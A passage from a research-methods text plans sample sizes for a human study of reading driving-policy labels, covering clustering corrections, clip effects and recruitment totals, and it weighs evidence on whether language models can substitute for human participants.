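Judgments by the same person are not independent, since someone who misreads a label will keep making the same mistake. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which multiplies n by

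1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the study needs 247 judgments from 13 people. In practice, most of these correlations are between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, the study needs 408 judgments from 21 people.

Comparing two groups requires more judgments. To distinguish readers who are right 80% of the time from readers who are right 65% of the time, researchers need about 138 independent judgments per group. The correction raises this to about 400 judgments, or 20 people, per group. The inspectors' task is slower, so each person judges only five pairs of policies for each kind of fault. This lowers the correction factor to 1.4, but each group needs 39 people because each person makes fewer judgments.

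Each reader makes a second set of 20 predictions, this time on new tracks. If readers' true accuracy is 80% on both kinds of track, ruling out a ten-point fall takes about 250 judgments on each kind. Twenty readers provide 400. The study should use as many new tracks as possible, because results from two tracks are weak evidence about a third.

The clips matter as much as the people. Some scenes are easier than others, and if everyone judges the same 20 clips, an unusually easy set will raise everyone's score. *Power contours* (2019) points out that the number of items then limits what a study can detect, even with infinitely many participants. If ρ_P is the correlation between one person's judgments and ρ_C the correlation between different people's judgments of the same clip, then P people who all judge the same K clips provide as much information as

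1 / [ρ_P/P + ρ_C/K + (1 − ρ_P − ρ_C)/(PK)]

independent judgments. With ρ_P at 0.1, this gives:

| Design | ρ_C = 0.2 | ρ_C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 people, the same 20 clips | 49 | 29 |
| 100 people, the same 20 clips | 88 | 38 |
| Unlimited people, the same 20 clips | 100 | 40 |
| 13 people, 20 different clips each | 90 | 90 |

Only the last design reaches the required 85 with 13 people. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, since participants in the word-cloud study gave almost identical answers to each question. New clips are easy to make in a simulator, so every reader should get different scenes, though readers of different codes can share a set to make comparisons between the codes fairer. Writers need to sort the same clips so that their agreement can be measured.

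The formula is only a guide. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) write in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that most sample-size formulas don't cover studies that present a sample of items to a sample of people. They review software for such cases, which researchers could use to simulate the whole design before they recruit.

Altogether, the study needs 435 people:

- 104 writers, 13 for each of the five copies and three controls
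- 140 readers, 20 for each copy and for the two policies with supplied codes
- 13 readers without labels
- 100 viewers, 20 for each copy
- 78 inspectors

Buçinca and colleagues excluded about 9% of their participants for wrongly answering questions such as what colour the sky is. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 480 people. They should exclude people only for failing such checks, not for doing badly at the task.

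### Language models as participants

Replacing several hundred people with language models would save a lot of money. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested this in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* by giving 14 models adapted versions of five studies in which people had used explanations of AI systems. They checked whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as the people had. The rank correlation averaged 0.65, where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse, and the averages for individual studies ranged from 0.51 to 0.76.

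This is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions. With three conditions, a random order has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. Two Claude models also clearly failed, with correlations of −0.5 in a study where health professionals had used explanations to improve a model.

Kenny and colleagues explain when a model should rank two conditions correctly despite its errors. The errors may be large, but they must differ by less than the gap between the human averages. Suppose readers score 80% with InfoGAIL's code and 65% with the K-means code. A language model that scores 15 points higher than people on the first and 20 points higher on the second still gets the order right, at 95% and 85%. If it scores 5 and 25 points higher, it reverses the order, at 85% and 90%. A correct order would not be enough for the proposed study, because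 its criteria are mostly absolute scores.

Paulo and Belrose tested a task closer to sorting clips. They examined features that an add-on network had extracted from inside a language model. For each feature, participants read five short texts and tried to find the one that didn't activate it. They were right 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores and were mostly lower, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns too subtle for people. But the participants were the researchers themselves, and with driving clips, a model might detect a difference of a few centimetres in the car's position that no viewer would see.

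Hoyle and colleagues found that the best language models were at least as reliable as a randomly chosen annotator when rating individual documents, but the result was less clear for whole topics. They acknowledge that their method replaces only a single annotator, although disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a poor topic. This matters for the claim that people share a label, because asking one model 13 times measures how consistent the model is rather than how far 13 people agree.

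Labels are also short, so a single word can change their meaning. "Keeps left clear" is almost the opposite of "keeps left". Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that models' responses differed notably from people's when a slight change in wording greatly changed the meaning. This was true even of a model trained on responses from psychology experiments. The researchers recommend checking models against people in every new application.

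Language models could still help researchers find unclear instructions before the study begins. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier work in which different models responded differently to the same description of a simulated participant, so researchers should try several. They could also give the models the readers' task, with the same scenes and labels. If the models matched the readers' accuracy on both good and bad codes, researchers could use the models to screen further copies of InfoGAIL and recruit people only for the copies that passed.
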